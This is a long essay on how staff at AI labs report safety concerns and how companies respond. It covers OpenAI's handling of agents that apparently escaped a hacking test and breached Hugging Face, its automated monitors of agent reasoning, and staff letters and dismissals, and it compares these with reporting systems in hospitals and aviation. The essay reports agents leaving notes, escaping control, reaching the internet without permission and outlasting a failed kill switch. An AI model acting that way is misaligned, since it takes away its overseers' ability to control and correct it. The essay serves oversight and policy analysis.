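The second change matters most for employees who notice something odd, because it would put their observations into the same process as automated alarms. But OpenAI's 30-minute targets cover only the alarms, not an in-person report that an agent is leaving notes.

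Automatic termination would help if nobody answered the pager, but that failure didn't occur in this case. It also depends on a working shutdown mechanism, and Robinson cites a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

Under the new rule, responders should pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. This rule would have been more useful on 27 June. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they should have paused the test under this rule. But someone would still have had to rate the alert as severe, and a responder could convince herself that a port sweep was a false alarm because it came from a hacking test.

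On 16 September, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the framework as a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

A post of 29 October described automated monitoring. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an AI reviewer checks agents' reasoning and tool use, and passes anything suspicious to an investigating agent that reconstructs what happened. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity through this system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the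 point at which the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

The replay is encouraging but not a demanding test, because OpenAI had already studied this incident closely and used what it learned to improve its monitoring. A real case in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, the Times reports that a retrospective review found other, undetected instances of unauthorised internet access.

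Better monitoring makes OpenAI less dependent on an employee happening to look at the right log, but it does less to improve how the company responds to a warning. The June warning also came from a monitoring tool, and people read it, but it did not prevent the attack. OpenAI has tested whether its monitors would catch the July agents, but it doesn't seem to have published a similar test of how it would handle the May team's observation if somebody reported it today.

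OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These reviews could give staff a set time to mention what they have seen, even if it seemed too minor to report at the time. The reviews alone would not have covered the ExploitGym runs, because those took place at the research stage.

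One sign that OpenAI now takes staff warnings more seriously is that in late September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. Earlier in the year, according to the two employees, executives had cited the release schedule as their reason for pressing on. The change followed a public break-in and months of scrutiny, so it is too early to tell whether OpenAI would respond the same way to a warning without that pressure. The dismissal of safety staff involved in the investigation, which *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October, adds to the uncertainty.

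## Why do AI lab staff take concerns to group chats, outside evaluators and the public?

An engineer who finds an AI agent misbehaving can file a ticket, but one who thinks her company is training its next model too soon has little to report in one, because no system has failed and perhaps nobody has broken a rule. She could still send her concern to Compliance, which would check that the right people are deciding. The pace of training is probably the chief executive's decision, and he or she has probably heard the argument already, so Compliance could correctly close the case the same afternoon. A faster channel wouldn't help the engineer, because she wants a different decision.

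### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who think an organisation is getting worse can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Voice includes petitions to management, appeals to a higher authority and attempts to stir up public opinion. Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes people put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work.

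Managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its strongest critics. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers want it to slow down. If 10 of them resign and the lab replaces them with people happy with the pace, only 20 critics remain.

Hirschman also noticed that people can't escape some harms by leaving. A researcher who fears that AI could kill everyone is no safer after she resigns. She may therefore stay even as things get worse, hoping to do some good, or resign and keep arguing from outside.

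| Route in 2026 | Exit or voice? | Whom staff wanted to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Office chats, encrypted chats and dinners | Voice | Colleagues, including those at other labs |
| Appeals to executives | Voice | People who can decide for one company |
| "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter | Voice | The US government |
| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff | Voice, with exit as a source of leverage | Lab workers |
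| Contact with outside evaluators | Voice | People who can examine a company and publish |
| Anonymous interviews | Voice | The public |
| Public resignations | Exit, then voice | The public and other lab workers |

### Chats and open letters

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in in July, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do. By September, many lab researchers were using office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to organise and raise awareness of the risks, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times that draws on a dozen employees. Some were in so many chats that they joked about losing count.

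A group chat among people who already agree shows each of them how many others share the worry, though it gives nobody in authority new information. Acting in large numbers also offers some protection. Suppose a company would dismiss at most five people, chosen at random, for signing a letter. Each signatory's risk would be at most 50% if ten people signed and at most about 1.3% if 394 did. The organisers would still be easier to single out.

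Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the Times that people had long avoided speaking too publicly because they were scared of seeming alarmist or extreme. He was describing lab workers from outside, and he wants more of them to speak up. If he is right, they feared for their reputations, which a rule against retaliation does little to protect.

In July, the petition "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A letter by three former OpenAI researchers said that 394 of the company's employees signed it. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* reported more than 1,100 signatures. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later counted 1,386, including her own, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading labs.

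Fear and delay explain little about this letter, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed along with staff. They appealed to the government because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Two people told the Times that companies also feared an agreement to slow down together could raise antitrust problems. An employee could therefore fully persuade her chief executive and still see no slowdown, which makes an internal complaint look futile even at a company that handles complaints well.

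The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff also aims at collective action. It began as an informal project to create stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on 10 September. She suggested that lab workers consider whether to leave and, if they stayed, how to use their leverage. In Hirschman's account, people have more leverage if they could credibly leave.

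In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published a letter known as "Right to Warn". Six of them withheld their names. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbade criticism, to set up anonymous routes to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. CASMI's *the open letter a disappointing focus on legalities over critical issues*, a commentary from a centre at Northwestern University, called it baffling that they worried about a piece of paper instead of warning people about real dangers. That seems unfair, because people can't criticise a company safely while a contract forbids it.

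Since then, companies have written reporting policies, and California and the EU have given some AI workers legal protection. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now call for a slowdown or talk about human extinction under their own names, and some executives at these companies sign the same petitions. Companies and staff still disagree about how much employees may tell outsiders.

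### Executives and journalists

Staff who write to executives are mostly trying to reach someone who can decide. Six of the Times's sources said workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. That same week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Staff pressure may have influenced both men, but Amodei had already signed the July letter, and members of Congress were calling for investigations.

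Staff may not know which executive to approach. OpenAI employees told the Times, in the report that DT Next carried, that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved. An engineer who wrote to Altman, the most powerful person in the company, about a gap in monitoring might not have reached the person who would fix it.

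The two employees who complained to the Times about slow responses were talking about specific weaknesses in security and monitoring, which someone could have fixed within days. Staff who want their company to change course rarely mention slow replies and usually complain that the company is moving too fast.

By November, some staff had stopped trusting their executives, which is a form of futility belief. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers and employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

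Mills reports what the sources feared but not why they went to a reporter, and some of them were outside the two companies. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. If staff knew about these steps, they evidently didn't think they were enough.

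### One researcher leaves and another stays

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs huge quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts received 100 million views, or reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

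Coxon said the Hugging Face break-in had increased his concern that companies could not control what they were building. "It was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped," he told the Times, which doesn't sound like a cost-benefit calculation. He also had a reasoned objection. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he considered Anthropic sincere but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In the thread printed in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he objected to anyone launching such a gamble from a private company's Slack and urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions.

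The researcher did not expect his departure to slow the race. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he presented it as one more insider speaking out. He left because he thought one company could not solve the problem, and he went public to reach people who might solve it together. He did not cite fear of Anthropic or slow answers from its managers as reasons.

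Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon but stayed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but thought Anthropic was doing its best. The two men had similar views of the danger and the company, so those views can't explain why only Coxon left. They may have disagreed about where they could do more good. Hubinger's candour also suggests that a senior researcher at Anthropic could criticise its plans without much fear, though a new recruit might be less confident.

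After leaving OpenAI, David Robinson complained that things had moved too fast for him to change the company's thinking. A quicker reply to any one message would not have solved this, because he was trying to change how colleagues thought about safety while they continued to make decisions.

### The October dismissals

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. All three had pushed to preserve people's ability to monitor AI by reading the reasoning that models write as they work.

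That summer, some researchers worried about new model designs that could reason for longer and write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki, and that by August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. Meanwhile, METR hired Greenblatt to help examine the logs from the break-in, so he was campaigning on model design while taking part in an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to.

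On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team questioned the three researchers and others, asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

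On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders defended the decision in a note that The Indian Express (2026) printed. The day before, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had put their side to the company's safety bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The table adds what each side told the Journal or posted on X.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They violated "clear policies" on sensitive information, and there was a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter describes | Korbak and Balesni believe it was their safety advocacy |
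| Raising concerns | It played no part, and OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for it | Colleagues are now afraid to do it |
| The rules | They were clear | Staff were still working out policies during the Hugging Face investigation |
| Talking to outside evaluators | OpenAI encourages it | It was part of Korbak's and Balesni's work |
| Signal | OpenAI had not approved it, but it was not the sole reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
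| The leak | It prompted the investigation | They were not the source; Greenblatt also denies it |
| An executive's e-mail | Wang's access was not itself a problem | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |
| Explanation given | Employment matters are generally private | They got no written reasons and no details of what they had mishandled |

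OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what the further breach of trust was, but that doesn't prove it has no case. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a mostly critical commentary on the blog thezvi, accepts that a company may have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to explain a dismissal. The messages may not settle the matter either, because messages that have disappeared can't prove a leak or clear the people accused of one.

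On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

Some of the public evidence supports OpenAI. Korbak had written openly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he could say so. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July petition, and there is no sign that the company dismissed anyone just for signing. The three researchers themselves wrote that, until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly.

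OpenAI removed three of its most prominent safety advocates at once and gave them no written reasons. It had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Aschenbrenner also says the company told him he would have kept his job if he had not sent the board a memo about security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

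The researchers' explanation would be much more likely if some of the other employees whom investigators questioned had used Signal in the same way, were less outspoken and kept their jobs. OpenAI has not released that information. The two explanations could also both be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against somebody else. Balesni suggested a more innocent possibility after the Journal's report, writing that part of him wished that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

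The three say a slow internal channel was not their reason for going outside their labs. Korbak talked to METR because it was his job. Balesni had already raised the design question inside OpenAI with people who could decide it, but he wanted several companies to make the same commitment, and OpenAI could not make it for the others.

The dismissals may still frighten people, whichever side is right. Employees who see a critic leave have to guess why, and Morrison and Milliken's work suggests they may well guess retaliation. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns, though this is second-hand and he is in dispute with the company. If staff feared only the rules on outside contact, they should have become more willing to use Compliance or the Integrity Line. Korbak's account suggests the fear has spread to internal routes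 too.

Some staff are still speaking out. Many people spoke to Mills in November, but anonymously, whereas several researchers had spoken under their own names in September. Fear could explain the change, but so could the subject, since anyone who describes an unreleased model to a reporter has an obvious reason to hide their name.

### The case for keeping it inside

Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Model designs could decide who wins an extremely expensive race, and OpenAI has grounds to worry about spies. Weeks before the Journal's report, the authorities arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal. Secrecy can also protect safety, because rivals may copy a design that makes models more capable but harder to monitor if they learn of it. After the leak, Pachocki worried publicly about a race toward such designs,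 and the dismissed researchers wrote that the leaked article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

There is also a case for raising concerns internally first. A colleague may be able to tell a worried researcher that she has misread a result, and a manager can change a training run, while an outsider can only ask for the change. Nobody can take back a leaked design, or easily undo a false alarm that millions of people have read. These arguments are strongest when the facts are uncertain and someone inside is willing to act. They are weaker when the researcher and the executives agree on the facts but she thinks they are making the wrong decision, because the same executives would eventually decide her internal appeal.

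*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three people who help AI whistleblowers, complains that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. A company can consistently do both if it wants to choose what evaluators see, but its staff then need to know what they may say. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set that out clearly.

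In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories that included model architectures. Under a similar rule, Balesni would have known what he could share, but he could not have discussed the details of the designs that worried him. The rule would therefore not have settled whether outsiders ought to know about them.

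On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI will choose which employees the team can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) An employee with a warning therefore can't count on getting a meeting with the team.

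Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They also let Apollo disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms keep rumours out of the report, and they should work reasonably well for claims Apollo can check against training data or monitoring records. They work less well for an employee who says her manager ignored a warning in conversation, because there may be no record of it.

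## What makes people use a formal channel?

Hospitals have spent decades trying to get staff to file formal reports but have seldom tested what works. Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, a 2012 review by an international network that assesses medical evidence, found only four studies that met its standards. Reporting rose significantly in two of them, but the reviewers thought the evidence too weak to guide practice. There is even less evidence from other industries, so the case for most remedies rests partly on reasoning about why they ought to work.

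### Replying to the reporter

A reporter who gets a quick acknowledgement knows that somebody has received her report. She and the colleagues she talks to learn from later feedback whether using the channel achieved anything. Feedback should therefore ease concerns about futility as well as delay. A risk manager quoted in *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* said of hospital staff, "When they see seriousness and actions taken, they report more."

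The best trial, from South Australia, compared 10 hospital units that received a package of changes with 10 that did not (Evans, Smith and colleagues, 2007, *Evaluation of an intervention incident aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting*). The package included training, a one-page form in place of a three-page one, a 24-hour phone line, and more feedback. On inpatient wards, it produced 60 extra reports per 10,000 patient-days, or about 66 more a year for a full 30-bed ward, with a plausible range of 26 to 106. Emergency departments also filed more reports, but intensive care units did not.

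The trial can't show how much of this was due to feedback, because the hospitals changed everything at once. The three units that held at least three feedback sessions produced more doctors' reports than the other seven combined. But elsewhere the organisers struggled to get doctors to attend, so the units that had more feedback may simply have had keener doctors.

*Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* (Vijayan and Limon, 2022) describes changes introduced one after another at a Californian children's hospital with 39 residents (doctors in specialist training).

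| Phase | Average reports a month | Change from previous phase |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 0.6 | – |
| Lectures on reporting | 5.8 | +5.2 |
| Senior leaders track residents' reports | 8.8 | +3.0 |
| Personal feedback to each reporter | 12.3 | +3.5 |
| $10 prize for the best proposed solution | 16.6 | +4.3 |

The researchers credit feedback with the largest increase, but their own averages rose more after the lectures and after the prize. They also found no statistically significant difference between the phases. The hospital had asked each resident to file at least four reports a year, or 13 a month across all 39 residents, so some may have been reporting to meet that quota.

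*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a pilot on two nursing units in which staff received follow-up reports. Incident reports rose from 4 to 10 a week, and the share about near misses rose from 6% to 47%. Near-miss reports therefore went from about one a month to nearly five a week, while other reports increased much less. Near misses are the incidents nurses most often fix without telling anyone, so the result is promising, but two units are a small sample.

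None of these studies tested the effect of faster replies alone. They suggest that packages of measures that include feedback increase reporting, but they don't show how much speed matters.

Feedback can also fail because of legal limits. People who run reporting channels told ACCA's researchers that privacy rules and possible legal proceedings restrict what they can reveal about an outcome. Their replies are therefore usually vague and can sound like a brush-off. The researchers recommend giving reporters a rough timescale and warning them early about these limits. Anonymous reports can also leave the organisation with no way to reply. The bank in the study received the same anonymous paper complaint three times. It had investigated and found nothing to support the claim, but couldn't tell the sender.

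The hospital trust in the study avoided some of these difficulties by using its intranet to publish answers to questions and minor concerns that accused nobody. When a nurse asked whether playing the radio during operations might endanger patients, other staff could see that management had replied. The trust also put an employee who had raised an operational problem on the team that solved it. ACCA's researchers argue that such responses build trust in a channel, so an employer needn't wait for staff to trust it first. That is plausible, but their evidence comes mostly from people who run them, who have reason to think well of the channels.

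### Turning a chat message into a report

In the earlier example, the engineer had little reason to file a ticket once she had messaged a senior researcher. If the researcher files it for her, the company still gets its record without extra work from her.

A company could let any reader tag a chat message as a safety concern. The tag would create a numbered ticket with a named owner and a copy of the original message. The engineer who wrote the message would get the ticket number and could correct any mistakes. Keeping her words matters because warnings weaken as people pass them on, as the requests for photographs of Columbia did.

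The engineering company that ACCA studied requires local managers to record concerns that may involve a breach of the rules. It gave managers at all levels manuals on when and how to do so, and interviewees described the recording as one of the main changes in how the company responded. The bank in the study classified only some routes as speaking up, and one of its managers said it was "missing a trick". The study has no figures on whether recording led to more repairs.

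Fixed rules about which concerns to pass on also make it harder for a manager to withhold one. Support from above helps too. An employee of the engineering company said colleagues sometimes wanted to deal with cases themselves, but backing from managers made it easy to refer them anyway. An official in the South-East Asian government recalled an inspector who preferred to wait even though leaders had already given staff permission to act.

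People may stop mentioning problems if they expect a formal case to follow. The cancer-ward nurse who phoned another unit about a misplaced bed didn't want to get anyone into trouble, and she might not have called if she had expected the call to start one. A company can reduce this risk by recording the fault without naming the person who mentioned it, and by letting staff ask for advice without starting a case. Somebody also has to be on duty to read the tickets the tags produce, because an unread ticket is of little use.

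### Stopping work before the review

A slow review is much less dangerous if the engineer can stop the training run herself, because the agent can do no further harm while she waits. Toyota uses this principle in its factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord if they suspect a safety or quality problem.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes similar authority for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Any staff member who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a run halted through one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found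 the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision.

Even when staff have the right to stop work, the formal response that follows needs to be quick. In an invented example, 200 people can stop a run and each does so mistakenly once every four years, which makes 50 false alarms a year. If each review takes an hour, the company loses about 50 hours, or 0.6% of the year. If each takes a day, it loses 50 days, or 14%, and managers will soon find ways to discourage people from stopping runs.

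Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could sabotage the project by halting it. She would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour. A more cautious alternative would let staff request a pause and have a compliance team decide promptly, but this would bring back some of the delay.

Her precedents show that the practice is workable. Construction and manufacturing firms commonly let workers refuse dangerous tasks, and airlines train junior crew to challenge their captains. But she gives no accident rates from before and after, so the precedents don't show that the practice prevents accidents. A car factory can also restart its line more easily than some AI companies can reorganise a launch. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task they reasonably fear will kill or seriously injure them,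 but this would not entitle an engineer to stop everyone else's work.

Defaults address another weakness, which is that nobody may be there to decide. On many Toyota lines, pulling the cord first calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the problem remains when the car reaches the end of the work station. OpenAI's plan to terminate runs automatically when nobody answers a page works the same way. The default fails if a careless answer is enough to cancel the automatic stop. For example, an engineer can press "acknowledge" to silence her pager and go back to sleep. It would be safer to cancel the stop only when a named person has recorded a decision and a reason for it.

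### NASA's confidential reporting system

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

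The process has several steps:

1. The reporter describes what happened and gives her contact details on a separate part of the form.
2. At least two analysts with experience in aviation read the report, looking first for hazards that need urgent attention. They may phone the reporter with questions.
3. If they find such a hazard, they send an alert to the FAA or another organisation that can deal with it.
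4. They remove names and identifying details, and return the contact section to the reporter as dated proof that she filed.
5. They add many of the anonymised accounts to a public database and print some in a monthly newsletter.

FAA rules forbid the agency to use reports made to NASA as evidence against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will generally waive the fine or licence suspension for someone who reported it to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must not have broken the rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still put a finding of violation on record.

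The system has received more than two million reports, which suggests that aviation workers trust it, though pilots also file to protect themselves from penalties. NASA can't order anybody to fix a fault. Once it has removed a reporter's identifying details, it also can't tell her what happened to her report, so she has to rely on the newsletter.

The Australian trial offers some support for sending reports to someone other than the boss. In the units with the new package, reports went first to a patient safety manager, because staff had complained that some nurse managers used reports against them. Anonymous reports increased, and staff were more likely to withhold their names when reporting the kinds of incident that often implicate line managers.

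An AI equivalent of the aviation reporting system would work less well for two reasons. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but an AI researcher mostly fears her employer, and a regulator can't promise that she will keep her job. Removing her name from a report also may not hide her, because perhaps only four people saw a particular training log, whereas thousands of pilots fly similar routes. The system would be most useful for faults that several companies share, such as a weakness in a common software package, and least useful for stopping an agent that is already running.

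Spelling out protections in a hotline policy can also make people less willing to report, according to IZA World of Labor, because it can make the danger of reporting more vivid. A company may reassure staff better by showing that people who reported still work there and are doing well, if those people agree to be identified.

### Deadlines with a consequence outside the company

Security researchers who find a flaw in another company's software often give that company a deadline and publish the details once it passes. The company then has a reason to act even if the report is inconvenient, because customers and hackers will soon know about the flaw.

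Publicly disclosing a software flaw seems to speed its repair. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. If a company would otherwise take 100 days on average, and has the same chance of releasing the fix each day until it does, the average would fall to about 40. They measured the effect of actual disclosure, and the threat of disclosure may have a weaker effect.

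Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. In *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), the team reported that companies fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it sent them under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average repair time fell from about 80 days to 52 over three years. The high repair rate is consistent with the deadline working, but there was no comparison group without one. The deadline also can't easily explain why repairs got faster, since the basic deadline didn't get shorter.

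If the engineer's formal channel became two and a half times faster, the wait would fall from 10 days to 4, just short enough for her to prefer it to messaging the researcher. Nobody has shown that an internal safety team would respond as strongly as software companies do.

An employee can't just copy the security researchers, who don't work for the company they are threatening to embarrass. She might lose her job, and publishing a hole in a lab's monitoring could help someone exploit it. A company could instead send any overdue report automatically to its board's safety committee or to an outside evaluator. Missing a deadline would then have a consequence beyond the team responsible, without making the report public. The legal time limits described earlier have a similar effect only if an authority enforces them.

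### A channel that has to resolve the dispute

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes dissent channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement, leaving them little obligation to act, from those that require the disagreement to be resolved. She recommends the second kind for a government AI project, using the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model.

At the commission, an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can take the matter to a three-person panel. Its members should understand the subject and ideally come from outside her chain of command. She can stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent her, and she can appeal the outcome. A surrogate would solve the bank's problem with its anonymous complainant, because the panel can question him and give him the answer. In Hastings-Woodhouse's version, members of the project's internal audit team might serve on the panel, and contractors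 could use the channel too.

Employees are less likely to dismiss a channel as futile if they know a panel must consider their argument and rule on it. But a panel can't meet within minutes, so it suits a dispute about next month's launch criteria better than a misbehaving agent. It also suits technical questions better than disputes about how much risk to accept. Three experts can decide whether a test was valid, but probably not whether the company should slow down. Most US agencies with dissent channels formally prohibit retaliation, but it has sometimes happened.

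For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send news of imminent threats to the president and other top officials. Its messages take priority over all others. In its first year, it cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. This is one of the few measured improvements in the speed of any warning channel, but it covers only delivery time, and a message that arrives in 10 minutes can still sit unread. The State Department practises sending CRITIC messages. An AI company could run a similar drill by planting a realistic staff warning and timing how long someone with authority takes to make a decision.

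### Escalation by outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that if the company ignores a serious finding, these evaluators first raise it with a senior employee responsible for safety, and go higher only if the problem is especially serious or remains unresolved.

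| Who hears the concern | What this adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Senior safety employee | One named person must review it and oversee the response | She may play down bad news or lack the power to impose costly changes |
| Board or another oversight body | A second opinion from people who can overrule managers | It may not be independent, or nobody may have defined what counts as serious enough |
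| Government body | Possible powers to investigate and require repairs | Companies may refuse to host evaluators who can go to the authorities |

During its March 2026 assessment of Anthropic's monitoring, METR found a bug that left the actions of some AI agents unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. METR's public report doesn't describe any formal procedure for escalating a finding. Informal contact was enough in this case because Anthropic agreed about the problem, but formal steps matter when a company disagrees or would have to delay a release.

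Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, and companies to say which recommendations they will adopt. This would set a publication deadline, so employees wouldn't have to impose one themselves. With quarterly reports, a finding made at a random point in the quarter would be published about six weeks later on average, so the earlier steps would have to deal with anything urgent.

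These procedures are for evaluators' findings, not employees' reports, but those findings could include employees' warnings. The proposal would give evaluators access to staff, meetings and internal chat, where they might come across warnings that staff never filed as tickets. They could also check what happened to those that were filed. Both would require access that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo restricts.

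### Do more reports lead to better outcomes?

The most widely cited argument for encouraging internal reports comes from the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. NAVEX, the hotline company, gave them anonymised reports from 2004 to 2017. Welch (2020), in *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, says companies with more internal reports had 6.9% fewer pending material lawsuits over the following three years and paid 20.4% less in total settlements. They also received lower government fines, and their employees made fewer complaints to the federal workplace safety agency.

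These findings are good evidence that a busy hotline isn't a sign of a bad company, but they don't prove that the reports reduced the lawsuits. A well-run company may get more reports because staff trust it, and fewer lawsuits because it treats people properly. If that fully explains the link, a badly run company that doubled its reports with a poster campaign, while its managers went on ignoring them, would face as many lawsuits as before.

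Welch describes an active hotline as a sign that employees feel comfortable coming forward, which is compatible with trust explaining most of the effect. His term hotline "use" also covers both how much employees report and how actively managers review those reports. If the reviewing is what prevents lawsuits, a company gains nothing by collecting reports it has no time to read.

There are also reasons to think that the reports help. The study measured the lawsuits after the reports, so the lawsuits are less likely to have caused the difference in reporting. Companies with more misconduct should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would tend to hide any benefit. The true effect could be larger than 6.9% or it could be zero, and we can't tell which from a correlation. The study is also about lawsuits and fines, and most early warnings about an AI system would never lead to either.

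### Hasty answers and too many reports

Any change that makes reporting easier could also bring in more reports than reviewers can handle, and any deadline gives reviewers a reason to close cases too soon. The English hospital trusts described earlier had both problems.

The earlier model shows when a faster but less careful answer is worth having. Suppose a team can respond in 4 days and be right 90% of the time, or respond in 1 day and be right half the time.

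| Formal response | Value if harm is 5 days away on average | Value if harm is 100 days away on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days, 90% correct | 38 | 85 |
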